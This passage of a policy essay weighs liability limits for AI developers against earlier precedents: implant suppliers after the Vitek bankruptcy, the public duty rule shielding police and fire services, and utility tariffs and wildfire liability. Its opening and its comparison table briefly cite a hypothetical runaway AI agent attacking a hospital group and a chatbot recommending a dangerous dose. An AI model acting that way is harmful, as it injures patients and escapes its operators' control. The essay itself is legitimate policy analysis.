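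Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. A waiver for developers would not restore those businesses' cover, and it could leave them worse off. If a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient can't sue the developer, the patient will sue the clinic, whose policy may now exclude the claim. After the runaway agent's attack, a waiver would move the loss to the hospital group and its property insurer, which know less about the model than the developer does. The case for a cap is stronger here because it would give insurers a known maximum loss, though it would not address the other two problems.

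### Fifty sets of rules

A developer releases the same model in every state, so a ruling in the strictest state can affect what it offers in all of them. OpenAI's complaint in Illinois about a patchwork of state requirements also applies to tort law. However, carmakers have faced the same problem for a century, and uniform rules could still be strict.

Medical device makers have had to pass a strict federal review in return for relief from state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts, or overrides, state product claims against devices that have passed the most stringent review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then fell. No federal agency puts frontier models through a comparable review before release, so preemption now would protect developers without requiring that scrutiny.

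### Dean Ball's three options

Dean Ball, the policy writer who proposed tort protection for certified developers, made a broader case for limiting liability in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in early 2025. He observed that liability is often limited for innovative technologies, such as Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media. This pattern suggests that limiting liability may help innovation, though cars developed quickly without a waiver.

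Software developers have never needed a statute of this kind because tort law mostly concerns physical harm, courts have struggled to define careful programming, and users click through contracts that disclaim liability. Ball expects AI to break this "liability wall". He points to a federal appeal in which Snap, the social media company, failed to escape a claim over a filter that displayed a user's driving speed, and to the suit against Character.AI over a Florida boy's suicide. He sees three ways to respond.

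Developers could defend the status quo by fighting liability bills one at a time in Congress and the fifty state legislatures. Ball considers this the riskiest course, because judges and juries created most of modern product liability without legislation. Even if developers defeated every bill, a court could still apply strict liability to AI.

As a compromise, developers could accept a central regulator, either an agency like the FDA or a private body like the one that oversees securities brokers, in exchange for a safe harbor or firm limits on damages. Alternatively, the industry or a standards body could write down best practices, and companies that met them would be protected. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Ball worries about the politics of a central regulator, and he expects courts to erode any definition of best practice over time.

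Under a new arrangement, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer could negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with terms that depend on the risk. For example, a florist would get generous cover from the developer and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could include compensation for third parties. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims.

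The contract scheme suits a business and its supplier, who can bargain over a foreseeable loss. It works much less well for strangers, because neither party to a contract has much reason to be generous to people outside it. In the hospital attack, for example, the developer's contract would have been with the criminal.

Ball concedes that liability of any kind only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, and he does not claim that contracts would cover them. He says the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them, and that nobody has good quantitative models of the risk. He suggests collective insurance with federal support, as in the nuclear industry, or technical standards aimed at catastrophic risk.

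This concession weakens the case for a waiver like SB 3444, which would have applied only to extreme harms. If managers ignore the chance of a $100 billion judgment, that chance isn't keeping their products off the market, so a waiver would do little to encourage innovation. It would reduce deterrence less than a waiver for everyday harms would, but victims would still lose their compensation.

### Useful products that never appear

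Liability for ordinary harms could plausibly keep useful products away from people. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to go to the emergency room may save a life, and the developer earns perhaps $20 that month. If the chatbot wrongly tells another user to stay home, the developer could face a claim for millions. The developer can avoid that risk most cheaply by having the chatbot stop answering medical questions. The Argument, which otherwise favors liability, accepts this concern and would require strong evidence of harm before restricting such advice.

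The best evidence for this worry comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which contained about five cents' worth of DuPont polymer. The joints began to fragment, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers did the same.

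Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patenting in implant categories with patenting in other medical device categories before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They used 46,645 US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, sorted into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated, to see the effect on makers of other implants, such as heart valves.

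After 1990, the implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 they would have averaged if they had kept pace with other devices, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Foreign firms, which could buy from suppliers less exposed to American courts, were much less affected, and hospital data showed no significant drop in demand for implant procedures. Both findings suggest that the lack of materials was an important cause of the shortfall. Polymer patenting did not decline, because DuPont had many other customers.

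Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They call the figure illustrative, and it does not fully account for any gain from fewer faulty implants.

Other research makes it hard to generalize from this episode. An earlier study of large American companies found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and Galasso and Luo had previously found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Their 2024 study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending major litigation over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of that type to the FDA. The effect did not spread to its other products, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and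 after litigation were safer. Liability seems to reduce innovation most when it falls on a supplier that earns almost nothing from the risky use and can easily leave that market.

### How far a model resembles a polymer

The U.S. Congress responded to the shortage by passing the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a supplier of raw materials or parts for implants is generally not liable to patients unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the agreed specifications. The supplier can ask a court to dismiss a suit early, before the expensive exchange of documents. Congress wrote in the Act that the protections "do not protect negligent suppliers". Implant patenting recovered within four or five years, but device makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities, so the Act may not fully explain the recovery.

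AI only partly resembles this case, but Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen there, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to startups that might go bankrupt after an accident.

| | Polymer supplier | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Many industries | Many industries |
| Income from the risky use | Negligible | Often substantial, as with coding agents |
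| Role in the final product | None | Builds many of the chatbots and agents itself |
| Knowledge of how customers use it | Little after the sale | Can monitor use on its own systems |
| Safety review of the final product | The implant maker must satisfy the FDA | Usually none |
| Someone else to sue | The implant maker, if solvent | Sometimes a business customer |

The resemblance is closest when a startup adapts a general model into a medical tool, such as one for reading X-rays, tests it and gets it through the FDA. If the startup fails and patients sue the model's developer, the developer might reasonably ban medical uses, as DuPont did. A narrow limit on liability like the one in the 1998 Act would make sense there, but injured patients may recover nothing if the startup, like Vitek, has no money left.

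The runaway agent is a different case because the developer trained the model, built the agent and set it to work. Under rules like those of 1998, the developer would count as the manufacturer.

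## Why can police and fire services rarely be sued for failing to help?

Police and fire services have older and much wider protection than implant suppliers, whom Congress protected with a single statute aimed at one problem. Judges created most of this protection, and legislatures wrote some of it into general statutes. It applies automatically, without an official granting a waiver in each case. Police and fire departments are public services, not utilities in the legal sense. A city's police department is part of the government, runs on taxes and doesn't bill the person who calls. A utility sells something like electricity to paying customers under a regulator's control, and other rules limit its liability.

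Someone who wants to sue because the police never came has to get past several separate rules.

### Suing a government at all

Sovereign immunity is the old rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Legislatures have since given up much of that immunity. New York did so in 1929, when it accepted liability under the same rules as individuals and corporations, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Ferreira v City of Binghamton* (2022). Congress followed in 1946 with the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States over federal employees' negligence wherever a private person would be liable under local law. If a postal van runs a red light and hits a cyclist, she can sue the government much as she would sue a courier company.

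The Act has exceptions, and the most important one covers any "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abuses the discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) sets out a test with two steps:

1. **Choice.** The employee must have had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. **Policy.** The choice must have been of a kind that involves public policy, such as how to spend a limited budget.

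Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in 1979 when he caught polio from an oral polio vaccine, which left him almost completely paralyzed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required. Officials had no choice about that step, so the Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. It contrasted an earlier case, *Varig Airlines*, in which aviation officials had certified aircraft without inspecting them. Those officials used spot checks because they had a small staff, and the government was immune because deciding what to check was a policy judgment.

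Lawyers call an act "ministerial" when it leaves no such choice. The LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* gives the example of maintaining something the government has built and operates. A government therefore has more protection when it decides how much to spend on safety than when its staff ignore their own rules.

The Federal Tort Claims Act gives emergency work no blanket exemption. In *Rayonier v. United States* (1957), a case about the Forest Service's handling of a forest fire, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Act excludes "uniquely governmental functions". But most police officers and firefighters work for cities and counties, where state law applies and claimants usually face a further obstacle.

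### The public duty rule

Under the public duty rule, police and fire services owe protection to the public at large, so an individual normally cannot sue them for failing to provide it. A negligence claim requires a duty to the claimant, and without one the case ends before the court considers whether the police were careless. In explaining the rule, the D.C. Court of Appeals has cited *South v. Maryland*, an 1856 Supreme Court case about a sheriff who failed to protect a man from a mob. In *Laratro v City of New York*, the New York Court of Appeals treated police, fire and ambulance services alike.

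Two cases made the rule notorious. In the first, a lawyer named Burton Pugach threatened for more than six months to have Linda Riss killed or maimed after she rejected him. Riss went to the New York police repeatedly, and a detective told her that she would have to be hurt before they could do anything. In June 1959, at a party for her engagement to another man, a caller warned her that it was her last chance. She begged the police for help, and they refused. The next day, a man Pugach had hired threw lye in her face, blinding her in one eye and scarring her permanently. After the attack, the police guarded her around the clock for three and a half years.

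In *Riss v. City of New York* (1968), the New York Court of Appeals rejected Riss's claim by six votes to one. The majority reasoned that a community can afford only so much protection, and that legislators and executives should decide how to use it. If courts made the police legally responsible for protecting everyone who could show they were in danger, the courts would in effect be deciding where the police went. The majority accepted that people could sue over city hospitals, transit systems and highways, where it thought the costs were more predictable. In its view, only the legislature could make the city pay for crimes the police had failed to prevent.

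The second case began early one morning in March 1975, when two men broke into a rooming house in Washington, D.C., and attacked Miriam Douglas on the second floor. Carolyn Warren and Joan Taliaferro heard her screams from the floor above. Warren called the police at 6:23, and a dispatcher sent cars but gave the call too low a priority. The two women watched from the roof next door as an officer drove through the back alley without stopping. Another officer knocked at the front door, got no answer and left. Warren and Taliaferro called again at 6:42. An officer promised help, but nobody sent a car. Thinking the police might be inside, the two women called down to Douglas, and the men found them. The men held all three women captive for fourteen hours, and raped and beat them.

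In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of the women's claims. The court adopted the opinion of the trial judge, who feared that juries would end up reviewing whether firefighters had put their hoses in the right place. Three of the seven judges would have let Warren and Taliaferro sue. Two of those three still accepted the general rule, and one of the two illustrated it with *Chandler*, a case about a fire service. The District had closed several fire stations to save money, including one near Mrs. Chandler's home. After her two children died in a fire, she could not recover damages because nothing distinguished them from other members of the public.

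Courts still apply the rule. The D.C. Court of Appeals' opinion in *Hoodbhoy v. District of Columbia* (2022) describes how a trial judge relied on *Warren* to dismiss a suit over a man's death. The suit accused the District of failing to enforce the conditions of another man's release.

### When a promise creates a duty

The main exception is for people who have a special relationship with the police. The New York Court of Appeals' *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987) requires four elements:

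1. The city took on a duty to act for the injured person, through promises or actions.
2. Its employees knew that doing nothing could lead to harm.
3. They had some direct contact with the injured person.
4. That person justifiably relied on what the city had undertaken to do.

The Cuffys owned a two-family house in the Bronx and had a long and violent quarrel with their downstairs tenants. One night in July 1981, after the male tenant attacked Joseph Cuffy's wife, Cuffy told a police lieutenant that he would move his family out at once unless the police made an arrest. The lieutenant promised that the police would make an arrest or take some other action "first thing in the morning". The family unpacked and stayed, but the police did nothing. The next evening, the tenants attacked Cuffy's wife and two sons with a baseball bat and a knife.

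A jury awarded all three of them substantial damages, but the court overturned the awards. One son lived elsewhere and did not know about the promise, so he could not have relied on it. Cuffy's wife and other son had relied on it overnight, but by midday she knew from looking out of the window that the police had not come, and the family could have left.

Earlier decisions described in *Warren* show how narrow the exception is.

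| What happened | Did the police owe a special duty? |
|---|---|
| Florida police agreed to be present while a man made deliveries in a secluded area. They did not protect him, and attackers shot him. | No, even though they had made a promise |
| A California dispatcher allegedly waited ten minutes before passing on a burglar alarm wired to the police station. | No, because an alarm is only a report of a crime |
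| An Arizona deputy followed two reckless drivers without stopping them. They hit another car, and five people died. | No, because the duty to arrest them was to the public |
| New York police did not replace a sick crossing guard, and a taxi hit a child. | Yes, because his mother had seen the guard every day and relied on it |
| A California officer investigating a crash led someone into the middle of a highway, where a car struck them. | Yes, because the officer created the danger |

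The police may also owe a duty to someone who helps them. In *Judge Stewart F. Hancock on Municipal Liability*, Hancock (1993) describes a young man who was killed after giving information that led to the arrest of the gangster Willie Sutton. New York's highest court held the city liable for failing to protect him.

The reliance requirement is hard for victims of domestic violence to meet. In *Valdez v City of New York* (2011), the police told a woman they would arrest her estranged boyfriend "immediately", but he shot her before they did. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against her.

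The facts were worse for the police in *Howell v City of New York*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2022. Dora Howell had obtained eight orders of protection against her former boyfriend. Since 1994, state law had required officers to arrest anyone who violated such an order. By her account, two officers came to her building three times within days, found him there each time and never arrested him. On the last visit, he was holding a pipe he had used on her door, and the officers told her they would arrest *her* if she called again. He later threw her out of a third-floor window.

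The majority held that she could not have relied on the police, since she knew he was free and nobody had promised to arrest him. This reasoning perversely protects a city whose officers make it plain that they won't help, while a city whose officers promise help and then forget may be liable. Judge Jenny Rivera objected in dissent that the claim had failed because the officers made clear they would not follow the law.

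### Constitutional claims and qualified immunity

Some victims have tried to avoid state tort law by suing under the Constitution. The federal statute Section 1983 allows suits against state and local officials who violate federal rights, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him into a coma in 1984, leaving him with permanent brain damage. For two years, the social services department of Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received reports of abuse, and a caseworker had recorded suspicious injuries during her visits. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the Constitution. They reasoned that the due process clause limits what a state may do to people but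 does not guarantee them protection from private individuals. A state does owe care to those it holds in custody, such as prisoners, because they can't look after themselves.

Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Wisconsin had done more than fail to act, because it had channeled every report about Joshua to one department. Neighbors, doctors and police officers who reported abuse therefore had reason to think they had done enough, and when the department did nothing, nobody else stepped in. This is a good answer to the claim that the state merely failed to act, but it shows only that Joshua depended on the department, and the majority required that he be in state custody.

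Jessica Gonzales tried a different argument, that a restraining order gave her a property right to police enforcement. Her estranged husband took their three daughters in June 1999 in breach of the order, which instructed the police to arrest violators. According to her complaint, she repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, for help from 7:30 in the evening until after midnight, and the officer who took her final report went to dinner. At 3:20 in the morning, her husband opened fire at the police station, and officers killed him. They found the girls' bodies in his truck. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected her argument. They reasoned that police have traditionally kept some discretion even under laws that say they "shall" arrest, and that a benefit officials can withhold is not property.

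Both decisions left states free to allow such suits under their own law. The Court in *Castle Rock* listed decisions from Oregon, Washington, Tennessee, New Jersey and New York that had allowed tort claims over unenforced restraining orders in some circumstances.

Gonzales had also sued three officers personally, but an appeals court had held that they had qualified immunity. Qualified immunity protects individual officials from damages in constitutional suits unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known about it. A court can find that an officer violated the Constitution and still dismiss the claim because no earlier decision had made that clear. Cities can't use this defense, but they are liable under Section 1983 only if their own policy or custom caused the violation, so a victim can lose against both the officer and the city.

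### Harm that the service causes

Most of these claimants were suing over harm that someone else had done. Private citizens also generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but they must not carelessly injure one. The court in *Warren* made the same distinction for the police. An officer who carelessly handles an attack dog, a car or a gun is liable like anybody else, because the duty to handle them carefully does not come from the job.

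Britain applies this distinction clearly. In August 2009, Joanna Michael called the emergency number from her home in Cardiff and reported that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. A neighboring police force took the call and passed on a summary that left out the threat to her life, and her local force gave the call a lower priority. By the time officers arrived, about twenty minutes after she first called, he had stabbed her to death. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court cited *Cuffy v City of New York* and held, five to two, that the police had owed her no duty in negligence. Her family could still pursue a human rights claim.

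Three years later, the same court ruled against the police in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76. The court held that the police have no special immunity. Like private citizens, they are liable when they carelessly injure someone but usually not when they fail to stop somebody else from doing so. The Court of Appeal had already treated firefighters this way in 1997. It held that a fire brigade has no duty to answer a call, but it made one brigade pay damages after an officer turned off a working sprinkler system and the fire spread.

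American law is less clear-cut. In *Ferreira*, a police team in Binghamton, New York, broke into an apartment in 2011 looking for a suspect whom officers had seen leave the night before and had not seen return. One officer shot Jesus Ferreira, an unarmed man who had been sleeping on the couch, and said he had mistaken a game controller for a gun. A jury cleared the officer of negligence but found the city liable and awarded $3 million. The city argued that it had owed Ferreira no special duty. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, warned that a decision for the city could protect it from claims over many kinds of harm caused by its own employees.

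The New York Court of Appeals held that claimants must show a special duty even when a city employee inflicts the injury, if the employee was doing governmental work such as policing. It then held that police who plan and carry out a no-knock raid take control of a dangerous situation, and so owe a special duty to everyone inside. Judge Rowan Wilson thought the special duty requirement unnecessary. His dissent listed more than a century of cases in which New York governments had owed people ordinary care, including one about a runaway police horse. The British approach supports his view, since it reaches a sensible result without requiring a special duty. Even in New York, a city acting as a landlord has to meet the same standard as a private landlord.

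California protects police and fire services by statute. Under section 845 of the Government Code, neither a public body nor its employees are liable for failing to provide a police service, or enough of one. Section 850 gives the same protection for failing to provide a fire service, and the sections after it extend this to shortages of firefighters and equipment. They also protect a fire department when it causes injuries itself while fighting a fire, although a public body can still be liable for careless driving.

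### Scarce money, elected control and work nobody can refuse

Courts have worried most about cost. In *Howell*, the majority pointed out that New York courts had issued more than 195,000 orders of protection in domestic violence cases in 2021, and predicted a significant effect on city finances. But the number of orders is a poor measure of how often careless policing leads to an injury. Judge Kenneth Keating, the lone dissenter in *Riss*, had used better figures. New York City was then receiving about 10,000 injury claims a year and paying out less than $8 million, from a budget of more than $6 billion. Those payments did not include claims like Riss's, which the rule excluded, so they can't show what such claims would have cost. But they suggest that courts could keep claims against a city manageable by requiring proof of fault and causation.

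A related argument is that voters and their representatives should set priorities. This is persuasive for the closed fire station in *Chandler*, where a jury would have been second-guessing a city's budget, but much weaker for Linda Riss. Keating noted that no commissioner had decided to ignore her for lack of officers. The people she dealt with had failed to follow up on good evidence. The protection for discretionary decisions already covers real policy choices, and the *Chandler* court relied on it as well as on the lack of a duty. The public duty rule therefore matters most where nobody made a policy choice.

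The judge whose opinion *Warren* adopted also stressed that police officers can't refuse the work. A volunteer can weigh the risks of a rescue and walk away, but an officer has to respond to whatever comes in, and can't pass the cost of lawsuits on to "clients". This is a fair reason to judge officers leniently when they make hard decisions in a hurry. It does not justify removing the duty altogether. American emergency rooms also have to treat people in an emergency whether or not they can pay, and patients can sue them for malpractice. (Hospitals do bill patients and buy insurance, so they can spread the cost more easily than a police officer could.)

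The same opinion addressed the complaint that a duty to everybody is a duty to nobody. The public could still enforce the duty through elections, internal discipline and the criminal law. An officer in the District who failed to arrest a lawbreaker faced up to two years in prison. These controls may well improve policing, but none pays the victim's medical bills. Keating called the result "false bookkeeping", because the city kept the savings from inadequate policing while people like Riss bore the cost. New York had created a compensation scheme for crime victims two years before her case reached the state's highest court, but the scheme covered only limited classes of people.

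## How do power, water and telephone companies get their liability limited?

A power company, unlike a police department, bills the people it serves, and a regulator usually has to approve its prices. Much of its protection from lawsuits comes with that approval. The company files a tariff, which lists its services, prices and terms of supply, including a limit on what it will pay if something goes wrong. The regulator can reject the tariff or ask for changes. Once the regulator approves it, courts apply the filed rate doctrine: they presume that the terms are reasonable and enforce them as law, even against customers who have never read them.

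### A telegram with an extra zero

In September 1917, the Barcelona office of Esteve Brothers cabled its New Orleans office an order to sell 200 bales of cotton. Western Union delivered the message as 2,000 bales, and the mistake cost Esteve $31,095. Western Union said it owed $4.65, its share of the price of the cable.

The company had long sold cables at two rates. At the basic rate, the sender took the risk of errors and could recover no more than the charge. For a quarter more, an operator repeated the message back to the starting point for checking, and the company would pay up to fifty times the extra charge. Esteve had paid the basic rate. (The higher rate would have raised the limit only to about $58, though the repetition might have caught the extra zero.)

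Before 1910, a telegraph company's liability limit was a contract term that bound only senders who had agreed to it. In *Western Union v. Esteve Brothers* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the limit applied to Esteve even though its staff had not used the company's printed form and did not know about the tariff. A 1910 act had brought telegraph companies under federal regulation and forbidden them to favor one customer over another. Western Union therefore could not exempt Esteve from the limit, just as it could not give Esteve a private discount. The rate had become "a matter of law", and a customer could escape the limit only if the federal regulator set it aside as unreasonable.

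### The wording of a current tariff

New York State Electric & Gas's electricity tariff, *PSC NO: 119* (2024), contains a typical liability clause. The company "shall not be liable" if the supply fails "because of the ordinary negligence of the Company" or because its staff, contractors or agents were careless. The tariff advises customers who need continuous power to arrange their own backup.

A separate clause covers injuries from electricity or from the company's equipment on a customer's premises, and makes the company liable only for "injuries or damages resulting from the negligence of the Company". A shopkeeper can therefore recover for a shock from a badly installed meter, but not for food that thaws in a blackout caused by ordinary carelessness. The company also makes small payments without a lawsuit. If it mistakenly disconnects a household for more than twelve hours, it pays up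 to $100 for spoiled food or medicine, and a business can get up to $2,000.

In 1978, the New York trial judge Myriam Altman refused to enforce one of these clauses. She reasoned that people's health and safety now depended on continuous power. But in *Lo Vico v. Consolidated Edison Co.* (1979), a higher court enforced the limit and threw out several awards for spoiled food, because the state regulator had validly approved the limit.

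### Low pressure at the hydrants

Tariffs protect utilities, and judges have also held that utilities owe no duty to many of the people who suffer when a service fails.

In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed a warehouse owner's suit against a private water company. The company supplied water to the city of Rensselaer's fire hydrants for $42.50 a year per hydrant. When a building caught fire, the company allegedly failed to provide enough pressure despite a prompt warning, and the fire spread to Moch's warehouse. The company had made its promise about the hydrants to the city, and the court did not believe it had also agreed to compensate every resident, which would have been a "crushing burden" to accept for a trivial payment.

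Moch's negligence claim failed too. The court treated the low pressure as at most "the denial of a benefit", much as courts applying the public duty rule treat a police officer's failure to arrive. The result is reasonable for a warehouse, but harder to defend for a personal injury such as a broken hip. The warehouse's owner knew what the contents were worth and could insure them, while the waterworks would have needed enough insurance for a whole city.

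### The blackout of 1977

On the evening of July 13, 1977, lightning struck transmission lines twice within eighteen minutes, cutting links between Consolidated Edison and neighboring utilities. The company's whole system then failed, and about three million customers in and around New York City lost power. The blackout lasted 25 hours.

Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued Con Edison for spoiled food and lost business. Con Edison's tariff excused ordinary negligence, so the chain had to prove gross negligence. It pointed out that a power line from New Jersey and a generating plant were out of service that night, and that the technicians who ran the backup turbines had gone home. It also argued that William Jurith, who was in charge of the system, lacked the experience for the job. Con Edison answered that the line had failed earlier, the plant was under repair and the evening peak was over.

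The jury found gross negligence, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co.* (1981). The court described gross negligence as a failure to use even slight care. The company arguably used at least slight care that night, but the court left the question to the jury. The evidence showed that an employee failed to follow instructions to "shed load", which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system.

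Other customers have found gross negligence hard to prove. A later New York court opinion cites a case in which a customer claimed for a refrigerator damaged after a storm and lost because there was no proof of gross negligence. The exception probably most helps businesses that can afford expert witnesses.

Julius Strauss, 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day of the blackout, he went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark, defective stairs. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, Judge Judith Kaye (1985) wrote for five of the seven judges that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, even though a jury had already found it grossly negligent. If tenants could sue, their guests, delivery drivers and the customers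 of every darkened shop could too. The court used the contract to set "controllable limits on liability".

Judge Bernard Meyer objected in dissent that nobody had shown the claims would cripple Con Edison, and he wanted the company to prove it. The regulator could respond to the claims by raising the company's prices, reducing its shareholders' return, or both. He thought it perverse that a company should owe less because it had injured more people. Meyer had the better argument on the evidence, since the majority cited no estimate of what the claims would cost. Making liability depend on a contract is also strange, because the grocery chain could recover from Con Edison for spoiled food while Strauss could not recover from it for his injuries, although he could still sue his landlord over the stairs.

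### Bound by a hot shower

Strauss lost because he was not a customer in the place where he fell, while a houseguest in Texas lost because the court treated him as a customer.

In February 2015, Fernando Ramirez was trying to repair the clothes dryer at his daughter's house in Laredo when he accidentally opened the valve on an unused gas line that nobody had plugged. The gas exploded and seriously injured him. A jury awarded him and his wife more than $6.9 million and put 34% of the blame on CenterPoint, the gas utility, which made its share about $2.3 million.

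An approved tariff has the force of law, so unlike a contract, it can limit a utility's liability to people who never agreed to it. In *CenterPoint Energy Resources Corp. v. Fernando Ramirez and Minerva Ramirez* (2022), the Texas Supreme Court held that CenterPoint's tariff defeated a couple's negligence claims. The tariff excluded liability for gas escaping from a consumer's pipes or appliances, and it defined a consumer as anyone "utilizing services". Justice John Devine wrote for the court that the couple were consumers because they had cooked on the gas stove and taken hot showers.

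The decision does not settle how a court would treat a claim by a neighbor who had never used the gas, or a claim for gross negligence, which the tariff did not mention. Courts in some other states have refused to go even this far. An Indiana court ruled in 2019 that the legislature had not given the regulator power to shield a utility from claims by injured non-customers. In 2012, a Missouri court held that the state's regulator could not take away even a customer's right to sue for negligence over injury or property damage.

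Telephone companies have had similarly mixed results. California courts have enforced their tariffs against people who were not customers and against claims for personal injury. A Maryland court read one company's tariff narrowly and held that it covered only direct customers.

### What the company gives in return

Devine relied heavily on the controls that utilities accept. A utility must serve everyone in its area on equal terms. It can't refuse to serve a frozen-food warehouse on the grounds that a blackout would ruin the stock, or charge it extra for the risk. It also can't raise its prices when claims go up, as an ordinary business might. The regulator sets prices to cover the company's reasonable costs and a limited return on investors' money.

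The regulator also watches how the company operates. In Texas, the Railroad Commission, which regulates gas utilities, can test equipment, hear complaints and seek penalties or court orders against unsafe service. Regulators also review big investments, because customers will pay for them over many years.

These controls don't always work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facing protests, Newsom drops most of plan limiting utility wildfire liabilities* (2026), Southern California Edison charged customers hundreds of millions of dollars for regulator-approved maintenance on old transmission lines but did not do the work, in the four years before its equipment started the Eaton fire of January 2025.

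### How liability reaches the bill

Suppose a utility has one million customers and running costs of $1.5 billion a year. Investors have put $5 billion into its plants and lines, and the regulator allows them a return of 8%, or $400 million. Customers must therefore pay $1.9 billion a year, an average of $1,900 each.

The power company's tariff excuses it from liability for outages caused by ordinary negligence. If the regulator removed that clause, the company might face another $50 million of claims a year and, very rarely, a blackout that costs $2 billion. The table does not include interest.

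| What happens | Average yearly bill | Effect on investors |
|---|---|---|
| The limit stays | $1,900 | They earn $400 million |
| $50 million of claims a year, and customers pay all of it | $1,950 | None |
| $50 million of claims a year, and investors pay half | $1,925 | They earn $375 million |
| A $2 billion blackout, which customers pay off over twenty years | $2,000 | The company must first find $2 billion |
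| A $2 billion blackout, and the regulator makes investors pay | $1,900 | They lose five years of returns |

The routine claims add less than 3% to the bill, which supports Judge Meyer's doubts about a crushing burden. Keeping the limit leaves the $50 million in losses with the households and shops that suffer them, rather than eliminating them. The $2 billion blackout is a better reason for a limit, although a high cap would limit the company's liability for it and still let people recover for smaller outages.

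If customers pay every claim, the company has little financial reason to be more careful. Liability deters a regulated monopoly only when the regulator makes its investors bear some of the cost. But investors who expect to bear it will want a higher return. Raising the return from 8% to 8.5% on $5 billion would add $25 a year to each customer's bills, even if there were never a big blackout.

### When the power line starts the fire

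Clauses that limit liability for outages give little protection to a utility whose equipment burns down a town. The utility has caused the harm directly, and the victims may be entitled to far more than the price of food spoiled in an outage.

California is especially strict with power companies. When a government takes land for a road, it has to pay the owner. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, owners can also demand payment when public works damage their property, and California courts have applied this doctrine to private power companies. A utility must pay for property that its equipment burns even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to Mondaq's *Looking Ahead At California's Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026), the courts reason that power lines serve the public, so the public should share the cost of the damage through its bills. The Texas court, by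 contrast, treated the effect on bills as a reason to limit liability.

Spreading the cost works only while the company can raise the money. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy in early 2019, after fires in 2017 and 2018. Inverse condemnation played a key part in the bankruptcy, according to Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing*. Fire victims became unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets and are paid after lenders who do.

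California responded that year with a wildfire fund, which a utility can draw on once its covered fire damages pass $1 billion in a year. Customers and shareholders each pay half of the $18 billion fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026). This form of collective insurance keeps the victims' right to compensation, but another catastrophic fire could empty the fund.

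### The fight in California in 2026

A 2025 law ordered state agencies to study alternatives. One agency, the California Earthquake Authority, recommended amending the state constitution so that utilities would pay only if they were negligent. It also considered ending subrogation, the right of an insurer that has paid a homeowner to recover the money from whoever caused the fire. Ending subrogation could by itself cut utilities' settlements by 35% to 40%. Insurers would bear most of that cost and could be expected to raise premiums.

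Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that utilities pay less to insurers, local governments, companies and some survivors. He argued that unlimited claims frighten investors, which raises borrowing costs and therefore electricity bills. The chief executives of PG&E and Edison's parent company had pressed for liability limits for more than a year. The utilities had also created a group that claimed to represent fire survivors and paid for advertisements about the rising cost of wildfires.

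Insurers, consumer advocates and survivors of the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people, opposed the plan. More than fifty survivors protested outside the governor's mansion, chanting that shareholders should pay. On August 29, Newsom gave up most of it. The bill he agreed on with legislative leaders, SB 492, would leave what utilities owe largely unchanged. It would bar private equity firms from investing in wildfire claims and deny chief executives their bonuses in years when their companies cause fatal fires. Survivors could go to court as before or choose a faster process, in which they would learn within 60 days whether their claim is valid and get a settlement offer within another 30.

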